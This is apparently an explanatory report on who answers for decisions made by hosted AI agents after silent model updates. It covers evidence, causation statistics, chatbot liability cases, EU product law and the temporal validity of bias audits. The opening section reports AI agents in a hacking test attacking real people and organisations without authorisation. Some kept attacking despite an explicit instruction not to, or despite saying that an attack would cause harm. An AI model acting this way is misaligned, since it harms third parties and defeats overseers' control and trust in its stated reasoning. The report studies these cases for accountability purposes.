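The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated rates in this way after an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test on 28 July 2026. Some of the agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. That count, which comes from reading the record, shows how often the behaviour occurred under the original conditions, but not which information would have prevented it.

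Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the most serious run. They had the agent's work summarised up to a key moment, as the original test software did on long tasks, and resumed the run from that summary many times. The model generated new outputs each time, so this was resampling rather than replay. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool results, so the new runs couldn't harm anyone.

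The investigators also edited the summary to test whether different information would have stopped the model. After they added 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was real and unrelated to the test, the model continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Three out of 25 runs is 12%, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 31%. The figure also describes an edited situation in a simulator, not the chance that the original run would go wrong in July. It still shows that the attack was more than a single unlucky draw and that even an explicit instruction in the summary would not reliably have prevented it.

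Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned the model separately about the same situations. It often answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked when they let it continue the task. For an ombudsman, asking the insurer's model "Would you deny this claim?" is therefore a different test from letting the agent process the claim, and a reassuring answer might be a poor guide to what the agent does.

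This evidence is limited because it comes from a simulation. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it detected simulated conditions too often for them to trust the results.

### Evidence that only the provider has

AISI had access that few deployers could get. Its investigators read the full reasoning of every model they analysed and worked closely with Anthropic on the transcripts. They could also still use Mythos 5 in the months after the incident. The insurer would usually have at most a summary of the model's reasoning, which may omit the sentence that led to the denial.

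The full reasoning would help the insurer but wouldn't settle why the model denied the claim. Järviniemi and colleagues call such reasoning crucial to their investigation, but note that it comes from the model under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify it. When a model went ahead with the attack, its reasoning explicitly mentioned possible harm, the most important point, in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also often justified its actions with claims that didn't follow from the evidence.

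The insurer also can't record the provider's added prompt text or filter rules, so it can't rule out that either has changed by October.

The provider may have logged some of this, but API providers commonly delete customers' inputs and outputs after about a month. Under a 30-day limit, the provider's copy of a March request would be gone by the end of April, more than five months before the complaint. Some business customers arrange for the provider not to store this data at all, which protects customers' privacy but removes the only copy that the insurer couldn't have altered.

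### Deletion duties

The insurer's own record contains a lot of personal data, and the insurer may have to delete some of it. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. This right is hard to reconcile with a log designed so that nobody can remove anything.

One solution is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be erased. NovaFabric can do this for some of its records. The log stays intact and its signatures still verify, but nobody can read the erased parts. The insurer could prove that it had recorded the claim, but it couldn't send the same input to a model again.

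A *legal hold*, an instruction to preserve records for a dispute, can suspend deletion. NovaFabric's holds currently apply to a whole registry of records, so one disputed claim would delay deletion of every customer's records until the hold ended. An insurer would need holds that apply to a single claim. It would also need a retention period at least as long as the period in which customers can complain, because a hold can't recover a file the insurer has already deleted.

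If the recorder masks personal data by replacing the customer's name and address with placeholders before saving the prompt, the saved prompt is no longer the text that the model read. A replay may still work, because it doesn't run the model. Resampling would send the model a different input, and the insurer would have to show that the difference didn't affect the verdict.

### Preserved weights

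In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Without the weights, nobody could test a retired model again. But the commitment does not include letting an ombudsman or an insurer query a model after Anthropic retires it.

To restore the March system, Anthropic would also need the other parts of the system it served that month and the same kind of chip. Some of these are hard to keep, because a provider has good reasons to replace old chips and shouldn't keep running software with known security flaws just because an old decision depended on it.

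Preserving a model's weights may not be enough to reproduce a past decision. Anthropic's token-selection bug of 2025 was in the serving software and left the weights intact. If a similar bug had turned an approval into a denial in March, Anthropic could load the preserved weights onto repaired servers in October and get an approval every time. To reproduce the denial, it would also have to restore the faulty software and the batch size that triggered the bug.

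## Attributing a decision to a cause and to a party

Suppose the insurer kept a full record of the March denial, and the provider confirmed that it updated the model in late February. If the customer proved that the update caused the denial, that would not settle whether the insurer or the provider must remedy it. The policy may justify a denial that an update caused, and an insurer may owe money on a claim even if every version of its model would have denied it.

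### The but-for test when the system answers by chance

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened *but for* a particular act. With an ordinary machine, an expert can undo a change and see whether the harm still occurs. If a model that samples its answers denies a claim after an update, restoring the old version only produces another random answer. Even if that answer approves the claim, the old version might have denied it the first time.

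The insurer can compare denial rates instead. The *excess fraction* is the share of denials after the update that go beyond what the old version would have produced:

```
excess fraction = (rate after - rate before) / rate after
```

If the denial rate for claims like this one rose from 3% to 40%, the excess fraction is (0.40 − 0.03) / 0.40 = 92.5%. Out of 1,000 such claims, the new version denies 400 and the old one would have denied 30, so 370 of the 400 denials are extra. If the rate instead rose from 30% to 40%, only 100 of the 400 are extra, and the excess fraction is 25%.

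In a civil case, a claimant usually has to show that the update more likely than not caused the denial. The excess fraction, the share of denials above the old rate, passes 50% when an update more than doubles the denial rate. If the fraction is 92.5%, all 400 denied customers could argue that the update probably caused their denial, including the 30 who would have been denied anyway. None of them could argue this if the fraction were 25%, even though the update would have caused 100 of the denials. Nobody can tell which 100, so the fair remedy is to decide all 400 claims again.

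### From a rate to a single denial

Treating 92.5% as the probability that the update caused this particular denial requires several assumptions.

The rates have to apply to this claim, because an average over all water-damage claims mixes strong claims with weak ones. If the old version already denied almost every claim that mentioned a slow leak, the update made little difference to this customer, even if the average changed. The best evidence would come from running this claim many times on both versions, which is possible only if the provider still serves the old one.

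The comparison can attribute the rise to one change only if nothing else changed at the same time. If the insurer released a new harness in the same week, the rise includes the harness's effect. Even with a fixed input, the comparison may not identify the component responsible. Facchini sent byte-identical prompts to the same dated GPT-4.1 snapshot in September 2025 and September 2026 and found a significantly different pattern of bias. This ruled out the prompt as the cause, but the study could not determine what had changed behind the snapshot's name.

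The estimates also have to be precise enough to show whether the rate changed. With 100 runs on each version, 3 denials on the old version and 40 on the new one leave little doubt that the rate rose. But with 30 denials on the old version and 40 on the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −3 to +23 percentage points, so the update may have had no effect.

The least obvious assumption is that the new version denies every claim the old version would have denied. Updates often change outcomes in both directions. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 corrected some of its old medical mistakes after an update and made new ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 claims, the old version would have denied 300, and the new version pays all of those but denies 400 others. The denial rates are still 30% and 40%, but the update caused all 400 denials. Without this assumption, 25% is only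 a minimum, and the true figure could be as high as 100%. The 92.5% is also a minimum, but the true figure in that case can only be between 92.5% and 100%.

For a single claim, the result depends on whether one keeps the same random draw or takes a new one. Suppose the system draws a random number between 0 and 100, and the old version denies the claim if the number is below 30, while the new version denies it if the number is below 40. A customer denied by the new version drew a number below 40. In 25% of such cases the number was between 30 and 40, and only then did the update make the difference. If the old version had drawn a new number instead, it would have paid the claim 70% of the time. Most of that 70% comes from giving the customer a second chance, since the new version would also have paid 60% of the time on a new draw, so the figure is weaker evidence against the update than it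 seems.

### The insurer's defence

The insurer might argue that it can't be responsible, because it neither made the change nor saw it:

1. A company is responsible for a wrongful decision only if it created the fault behind the decision, or could have known of the fault and prevented the harm.
2. The update created the fault.
3. The insurer did not make the update.
4. The insurer could not have known about it.
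5. Therefore, the insurer is not responsible for the denial.

Premise 2 needs the kind of evidence just described. Premise 3 is true, and premise 4 has some support. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages.

But the insurer chose a component that another company could change. It couldn't have stopped the update in February, but when it designed the agent it could have pinned a snapshot, run an open-weight model or required a person to check each denial. To see the need for these precautions, it only had to foresee that there would be updates. This argument is weaker if the insurer did pin a snapshot and the provider changed something that pinning doesn't cover.

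Premise 4 also fails if the insurer could have noticed the change by monitoring. Suppose it had re-run 20 saved claims that it ought to pay every week, and investigated whenever the model denied four or more. If each claim's denial rate rose from 3% to 40%, this check would catch the rise in the first week about 98% of the time, with a false alarm about once in seven years. To catch a rise from 30% to 40% four times out of five, the insurer would need about 360 runs on each version. The excuse that nobody could have noticed is therefore weakest when the update most clearly caused the denials. That excuse is much stronger for a rare fault such as Anthropic's 2025 routing error, which Anthropic took weeks to find.

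The insurer also profits from the agent, because it pays fewer people to assess claims. If it could keep those savings and leave customers to bear the cost of mistakes, it would have little reason to prevent them. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company answers for what its human staff write or sign. This reply would make the insurer pay whether or not it did anything wrong, which contradicts premise 1 and means the reply can't show that the insurer was careless. The provider also profits from the agent.

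The defence therefore does not justify refusing a valid claim. It has more force when the ombudsman considers whether to criticise the insurer's conduct. An insurer that pinned a snapshot, tested it weekly and still missed a rare fault deserves less blame than one that used an alias and never checked it.

### The provider's defence

The provider can reply that it neither made the decision nor saw it. It didn't know the policy, the plumber's report or the insurer's instructions. The update may have improved the model for most customers. The insurer decided to send the model's verdict as a letter and accepted terms that let the provider change the model.

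On the other side, the provider made the update, had the best chance to test it and was the only company that could have announced it. Even without seeing this claim, it could have foreseen that some customers use fixed prompts to make decisions about people and that an update would change some of those decisions. Its ignorance of the claim is a good reason not to make it judge the claim. But it needed no knowledge of insurance to publish the date of the update, so that ignorance does little to excuse its failure to do so.

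Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, accept that leading AI developers may often react fastest and have the most direct control, but add that others "cannot slough off all their duties to them". They propose that each layer of the supply chain answer for its own contribution. In this case, the provider would answer for testing and announcing the update, and the insurer for the denial.

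### The problem of many hands

Dividing responsibility by contribution works only if the contributions can be separated. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to identify anyone who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980, and Facchini argues that renting a model from a provider creates this problem.

Neumann and Singh compare AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that spoiled the taste and the fault may lie in the combination. Suppose the insurer's agent normally denies 3% of claims like this one. A new prompt written by the insurer and the provider's update would each raise the rate to 5% alone, but together they raise it to 40%. Undoing either change would bring the rate back to 5%, so each has an excess fraction of (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 87.5%. The two fractions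 add up to 175%, so they can't serve as shares of the blame.

Each company could truthfully say that its own change was almost harmless in its own tests. The customer shouldn't have to wait while the companies argue. A sensible rule lets the customer claim from one easily identified company, here the insurer, which can then recover money from the others. Liability law often works this way.

### Chatbot cases in Canada and Germany

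The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

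Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

A German case tested a defence like the insurer's more directly. In April 2025 the chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company, falsely told a user that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour in May 2026, and the association has published the judgment.

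Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it using only the company's own accurate texts. It also argued that nobody could establish whether the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the answer. The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool under the company's control, even if outsiders couldn't follow how it reached a particular answer. It cited as proof that, after the complaint, Aesthetify had the chatbot's instructions changed and a keyword filter added, and the false answers stopped. By that reasoning, an insurer that can fix its agent in October would struggle to argue that it had no control over it in March.

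The ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability (liability without fault) for what companies' chatbots say on their websites. This suggestion goes somewhat beyond these two cases. The Canadian tribunal found a lack of reasonable care, though without examining how the chatbot worked. The German court mainly ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims, and the only money it awarded the association was €260 in costs for its warning letter, plus interest.

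Companies have also lost cases over their own AI products. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports that a Hamburg court held Grok's operator liable for a false public statement about an association's funding. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court granted two publishers most of the injunction they sought against Google, whose AI search summaries had linked the publishers to fraud. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers.

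None of these cases settles how a deployer and a model provider should share liability for a silent update. They also concern false statements, whereas the insurer's agent made a decision. DLA Piper found no comparable US ruling as of June 2026. It notes that a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. An insurer sued in California could not use the model's autonomy as a defense, but it could still try to show that the provider's update caused the denial.

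### Evidence of an answer that nobody can reproduce

The claimants in these cases did not need to reproduce the chatbots' answers. Moffatt had a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee had admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words". The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Aesthetify also admitted the false answers, calling them a regrettable technical error, so the Hamm court did not have to decide whether the chatbot had produced them.

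The Munich publishers relied on copies of Google's summaries from three dates in January and February 2026. Google replied that machine learning had since revised the original text, so it could no longer be retrieved and there was no danger of repetition. The court still granted most of the injunction. Google also objected that the application did not specify the search terms, but the court found the captured text precise enough to define what Google must not repeat. This was an interim proceeding, which requires less proof than a full trial.

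Missing records can count against the company that should have them. Air Canada disputed Moffatt's figure for the reduced fare but gave no figure of its own. The tribunal drew an *adverse inference*, meaning it assumed the airline had withheld the evidence because the evidence would not have helped its case. That inference was about a fare, not a chatbot log, but a court could reason the same way about an insurer that can't produce its own record of a denial. An adverse inference applies only when a party doesn't sufficiently explain why evidence is missing, so an insurer could more easily excuse the loss of records that only the provider ever held.

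The insurer's customer can easily prove the output with the denial letter, and a court can judge the claim on the policy and the plumber's report. The cause of the output matters much more if the insurer later sues the provider, and screenshots would be of little use in that suit.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) deals with many of these problems, but only for certain kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under its 1985 predecessor.

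The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text prepared for signature, states in its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) that software is a product even when customers use it over the internet, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. Neither purely financial loss nor discrimination qualifies by itself. A wrongly denied insurance claim therefore seems to fall outside the directive, and the customer would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

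Suppose instead that a company sells a leak detector that uses a hosted model to decide when to shut off a home's water. After an update, the model misses a leak and the water ruins the floor. The directive would apply because the ruined floor is property damage.

Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, including an update, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through another company, or if it authorises or consents to another company supplying them. The detector's maker built the hosted model into its product, so it probably could not escape liability by showing that the model worked well on the day of sale. It might argue that it never consented to an update it didn't know about,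 and the directive doesn't expressly address silent updates.

The model's provider can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. It has a defence if the fault lies in the detector's design or in the instructions the detector's maker gave it. When both companies are liable, the householder can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can pursue the other. Neither can limit its liability to the householder by contract. The directive therefore leaves the companies, rather than the injured person, to deal with most of the problem of many hands.

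A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the defendant may have to compile new documents from its data. But the right covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. A householder who sues only the detector's maker can't use this right to obtain the provider's logs, which is a good reason to sue both.

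The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes some of this in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The defect |
| The product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The defect |
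| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

According to the recitals, the safety rules include any legal requirement that a product be able to log its operation. But a company that has lawfully deleted its logs may not be breaching the duty to disclose, because the logs are no longer at its disposal. This matters because a claim can arise up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and longer for some injuries, and by then the provider will usually no longer have its copies.

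The last row of the table helps claimants most in AI cases. The recitals name machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works, but must show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a word the directive doesn't define. An excess fraction of 92.5% would presumably be enough to show a likely causal link, while 25% probably would not.

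Evidence about a whole group of products may also help. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The court held that a device could count as defective if its product group failed significantly more often than normal, even without proof that the individual device was faulty. A householder could try to extend this reasoning to every detector that relied on the updated model.

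The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. With a saved copy of the model's output, the detector's maker might be able to show that the model had issued the command to shut off the water and that the householder's own valve had jammed, but it could not show this with only the model's name.

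## How long an audit result stays valid

A lawsuit usually concerns one decision, but an insurer may also have to show that its agent treats groups of customers fairly. An auditor can test this by sending the agent many claims that are identical except for a trait such as the customer's name. Suppose an auditor did this in January and found that the agent treated customers with English and Polish names alike. In October the customer with the burst pipe, who has a Polish name, tells the ombudsman that her name counted against her, and the insurer produces the January report in response.

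An audit report's value depends on its *temporal validity*, which Facchini defines as the period over which the audit result accurately describes what the audited model name returns. That period can be short even if the auditor made no mistakes. An audit of gemini-3.7-flash was valid for at most eight weeks before Google redirected the name to another model.

A result can also stay true without anyone knowing it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim *bound* if the system's name refers to the same configuration for as long as people rely on the claim, and *unbound* otherwise. The October system might treat Polish names exactly as the January system did, but if its configuration has changed, the January claim is unbound and only a new test can show whether it is still true.

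### Evidence anchoring

According to Facchini's theory of *evidence anchoring*, whether an audit can serve as evidence over time depends on where the audited property resides and who controls changes to the model. The property may be a flaw unique to one model, or a bias shared by a whole class of models because their developers trained them on similar data. An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides when the model changes, so it also decides when its audit expires.

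Facchini studied the case in which a whole class of models shares the bias and a provider controls the model, and made four propositions about it:

1. *Class persistence:* a property of the class persists when the provider changes the model in use.
2. *Object-bound expiry:* evidence about one model expires through version drift or product drift, whether or not the property persists.
3. *Unobservable expiry:* neither the deployer nor the regulator can see the expiry in the evidence or in the model's response, and no provider has to announce it.
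4. *Misanchored accountability:* a deployer that relies on such an audit is explaining a model it doesn't control, using evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

Facchini tested class persistence and expiry by experiment and looked for evidence of unobservable expiry in providers' documents. The fourth claim, misanchored accountability, follows from these three claims. Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can be consistent with the theory but are not an independent test of it.

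### 248,400 funding decisions

In the experiment, each model played a venture capitalist. It read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, decided whether to invest and named an amount in euros. The pitch was the same for all 36 invented founders, whose names were meant to signal their gender and one of six origins (White American, Latinx, French, Roma, Han Chinese or Kurdish). Each founder appeared with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

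That makes 216 profiles. Facchini sent each one 25 times, or 5,400 calls per run. On 14 September 2025, Facchini ran four models once each, and on 14 September 2026, six models once each. On 18 and 19 October 2026, Facchini ran six models once with the original pitch and once with each of five new ones. The 46 runs add up to 248,400 calls over 13 months.

Facchini measured each effect with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The largest effect that every model showed was a premium for founders from elite universities, so Facchini used it as a test case. Facchini doesn't claim the premium is unfair, since an investor might have economic reasons for it.

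### gpt-4.1 after a year

Of the four models from 2025, only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Facchini compared nine effects between the two dates, covering the founder's education, gender, origin and university country. Together, the effects differed significantly (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 tries.

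The elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from €16,950 to €12,966 per founder. The premium for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. The penalty for a Chinese university shrank from 0.24 to 0.10.

However, no single change was statistically significant on the strictest test, which assessed whether each result would hold for names beyond the 36 in the study and corrected for multiple comparisons. Facchini made nine comparisons, which increased the chance of a false positive. The correction raised the p-value for the change for French names from 0.015 to 0.131. The drop in the elite premium was significant on a weaker test that treated every call as independent, but its corrected p-value on the strictest test was 0.585. There is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but not that any particular effect did.

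Facchini repeated the gpt-4.1 run five weeks later to measure how much the results vary over a short period. The elite premium barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38. For four of the nine effects, including the elite premium, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. For female, Latinx and Kurdish founders, the two changes were closer in size, so ordinary variation could explain the change over the year.

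### Successors and five-week repeats

When a provider retires a model, the deployer usually moves to a successor, which takes over the old model's work but not its audit. Facchini compared four models with their successors, and the overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. The elite premium, averaged over all founders, changed as follows:

| Old model | Successor | Old premium | New premium |
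|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-sol | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | gemini-3.7-flash | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| mistral-large-2411 | mistral-large-2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Only DeepSeek's change remains statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons. The two OpenAI models ran on the same day, but the other pairs ran a year apart, so the differences within those pairs may partly reflect changes in how the models were served.

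DeepSeek's bias also changed form between versions. V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. V4 Pro funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An audit that measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have shown the gap shrinking by more than two-thirds.

Five models ran twice in 2026 under the same name, five weeks apart:

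| Model | Elite premium, September | Elite premium, October | Change established after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | No |
| mistral-large-2512 | 0.51 | 0.57 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | No |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Yes (p = 0.009) |

Claude's premium nearly doubled, from €36,709 to €71,130. Cohen's d understates this rise because Claude's amounts also became more spread out. The share of founders to whom Claude offered exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%.

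Facchini's code and settings were the same both times. But the p-value corrects only for the nine effects tested on Claude. Correcting for all five models would raise it to about 0.045, close to the usual 0.05 threshold. Facchini also repeated the tests on each model only once, so the study can't show whether Claude changed permanently or varies this much from one run to the next.

Such a change could happen without a new model name, because Anthropic's promise of fixed weights doesn't cover its serving infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, when customers notice unexpected differences under a stable name, the differences are minor and an infrastructure update is "the most likely cause". If an update did cause the rise in October, its effect might matter to a founder from Utah or Sussex.

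### Version drift or a substituted model

Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it served gpt-4.1 or replaced it with another model under the same name, because both could change the answers in the same way. The software that collected the answers in 2025 also didn't save the model name in each response, so the only evidence that gpt-4.1 answered is the code that requested it. For the other three models, billing records from September 2025 roughly match the number of input tokens, but OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far.

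Saving the model name would have helped only to a limited extent, because the provider supplies it. Facchini saved it in 2026, and it matched the name in the request every time, including in both Claude runs.

Independent evidence suggests that the system behind this snapshot kept changing. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 and recorded the system fingerprint each time. They found 163 different fingerprints, the most common of which appeared in only 8.4% of responses. An auditor who discarded the results at every new fingerprint would have had to start again more than twice a day. The changing fingerprints make version drift plausible, but they don't show that any of these configurations treated founders differently.

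### Notice periods and contracts

To find out what warning deployers get, Facchini analysed 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. One person classified the passages, with a language model's help. The stated notice periods for generally available models ranged from none to six months:

| Company | Stated minimum notice | What happened to the model in the study |
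|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | gpt-4.1 got 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | mistral-large-2411 got 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek V3.1 left the shared service on 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None for stable models | gemini-2.0-flash got 3.5 months |

Both models that Facchini could compare with a stated minimum got only half the promised notice. OpenAI announced the gpt-4.1 shutdown on 14 October 2026 and set it for 14 January 2027. OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline when safety or compliance requires one, but Facchini found no reason given for gpt-4.1. OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5 and o3, so the policy has some value, but a deployer can't count on it.

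Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* also promises that generally available models receive no silent updates. It doesn't specify whether the promise covers filters and serving software, and it warns that customers who use an alias may still get silent changes.

Anthropic has kept its promise more reliably, but has also weakened it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows between 60 and 62 days' notice for each model whose retirement it announced in 2026. An older version of the page, *Model Deprecations*, whose latest entry dates from September 2024, promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed availability until at least a year after launch. It listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet as active, but Anthropic gave customers 76 days' notice before retiring that model in October 2025.

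A provider can shorten such a promise because it appears in documentation rather than in the contract. The contracts guarantee neither a stable model nor advance notice of changes. Google may discontinue any API at any time without liability. OpenAI's customers may end the contract if OpenAI materially reduces the service's functionality, but that doesn't let the insurer keep the model it audited. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, which Facchini did not examine.

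New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, and no stated notice period is that long. Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date for each active model, and Fable 5.1's is a year after its release. If Anthropic keeps to that date, which it calls tentative, an audit done at release could refer to the same weights for the full year. But people can't detect version drift from a retirement date. The pattern of bias in gpt-4.1 changed, and even a year's notice of its shutdown would not have told anyone about that change.

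### What an old audit is still good for

An auditor who reported in September 2025 that these models favoured founders from elite universities would still have been right about the direction of the bias 13 months later. With the original pitch, the elite premium was positive in all 16 runs across five providers. In October 2026 it also held in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch after correction, and all three exceptions came from gpt-5.6-sol.

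This is a good reason to keep old audits. A regulator deciding which biases to look for, or an insurer deciding what to test first, may need to know a bias's direction more than its exact size. But Facchini chose the elite premium partly because every model showed it, so it was more likely than most biases to last. In the same study, gpt-4.1's premium for French names seems to have vanished.

Other biases have reversed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White-sounding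 names. The reversal depends on a single older model, but *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) also found no steady trend across five generations of OpenAI models, with bias often rebounding in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that post-training made demographic biases in hiring decisions more similar across models, which gives some support to the idea that a whole class of models can share a bias. But models could also lose or reverse a shared bias together if their developers change their training methods in similar ways.

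Knowing the direction of a gap is also not enough when a rule sets a numerical limit. Suppose the insurer tolerates a gap of up to two percentage points in denial rates, and the January audit found a gap of one point against Polish names. If the gap had grown to five points by March, the audit result would still be right about the direction but wrong about whether the insurer met its own standard.

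The insurer's position is even weaker. Its audit found no gap, so there is no direction of bias that could persist. Evidence that biases tend to last can help show that a known bias continues, but it can't help a company show that a new one hasn't appeared. It therefore doesn't support continued reliance on clean audits, which are the ones companies most want to keep using.

### Auditing a snapshot, a class or a process

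The insurer could have its auditor test one snapshot, a class of models, or the same agent again and again:

| What the auditor tests | What the result can support | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | The size of a bias on one date | Version drift or retirement |
| A model class | A bias that many models share | A new generation trained differently |
| A continuous process | A recent estimate, and roughly when it changed | Tests that are too small or measure the wrong thing |

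A snapshot audit is the simplest kind and gives the most precise answer about the model the insurer uses. But Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a regulator who can't tell whether the system has changed must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or assume that any response might come from an uncertified system.

Facchini recommends testing a property across a provider's successive models, so that the evidence still holds after a model is replaced. This works for a finding such as the elite premium, but it can't guarantee that the next model will behave like the earlier ones.

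Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose a stricter form of class audit. The model's owner tells the auditor which models it might switch to, and the auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to find which of those models would preserve the audited property. They prove that this is possible for any finite set of candidate models, given enough samples, but not for every infinite set. The method would require providers to describe possible updates in advance, and current providers often don't describe updates even after making them.

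The auditor also needs to know which property an update preserves. Ajarra and Basu mainly study *statistical parity*, the absolute difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the insurer's agent approves 90% of claims from one group and 87% from the other, the difference is 3 percentage points. If an update changed these rates to 87% and 90%, the difference would still be 3 points, even though the agent would now favour the other group. Facchini's class persistence instead means that the direction of the difference stays the same, while its size may change.

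A continuous process treats each result as temporary. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that records, for each piece of evidence, the configuration tested, a review date and the changes that would invalidate it. A small change to a minor component might need only a note, while a new model might need a full retest. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) instead proposes basing the interval between audits on how quickly the same kind of evidence has lost its value in the past. That rate would be a poor guide to any one model, since Claude's premium rose sharply while gpt-4.1's hardly moved over the same five weeks.

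Frequent tests also have to be large enough to detect a change in fairness. Chauvin and colleagues' probes cost very little and can show that a model has changed, but not that it has become less fair. Facchini calculates that two runs of 5,400 calls each can detect a change of 0.10 in the elite premium about 80% of the time. With 500 calls per run, the smallest change an auditor could detect as reliably would be about 0.33, nearly twice Claude's rise of 0.17.

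Even large tests can miss a bias that shifts from one outcome to another, as it did between DeepSeek's two models. If the insurer monitored only payouts on approved claims, it could report a shrinking gap while its agent denied a growing share of claims from customers with Polish names.

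## What the law requires today

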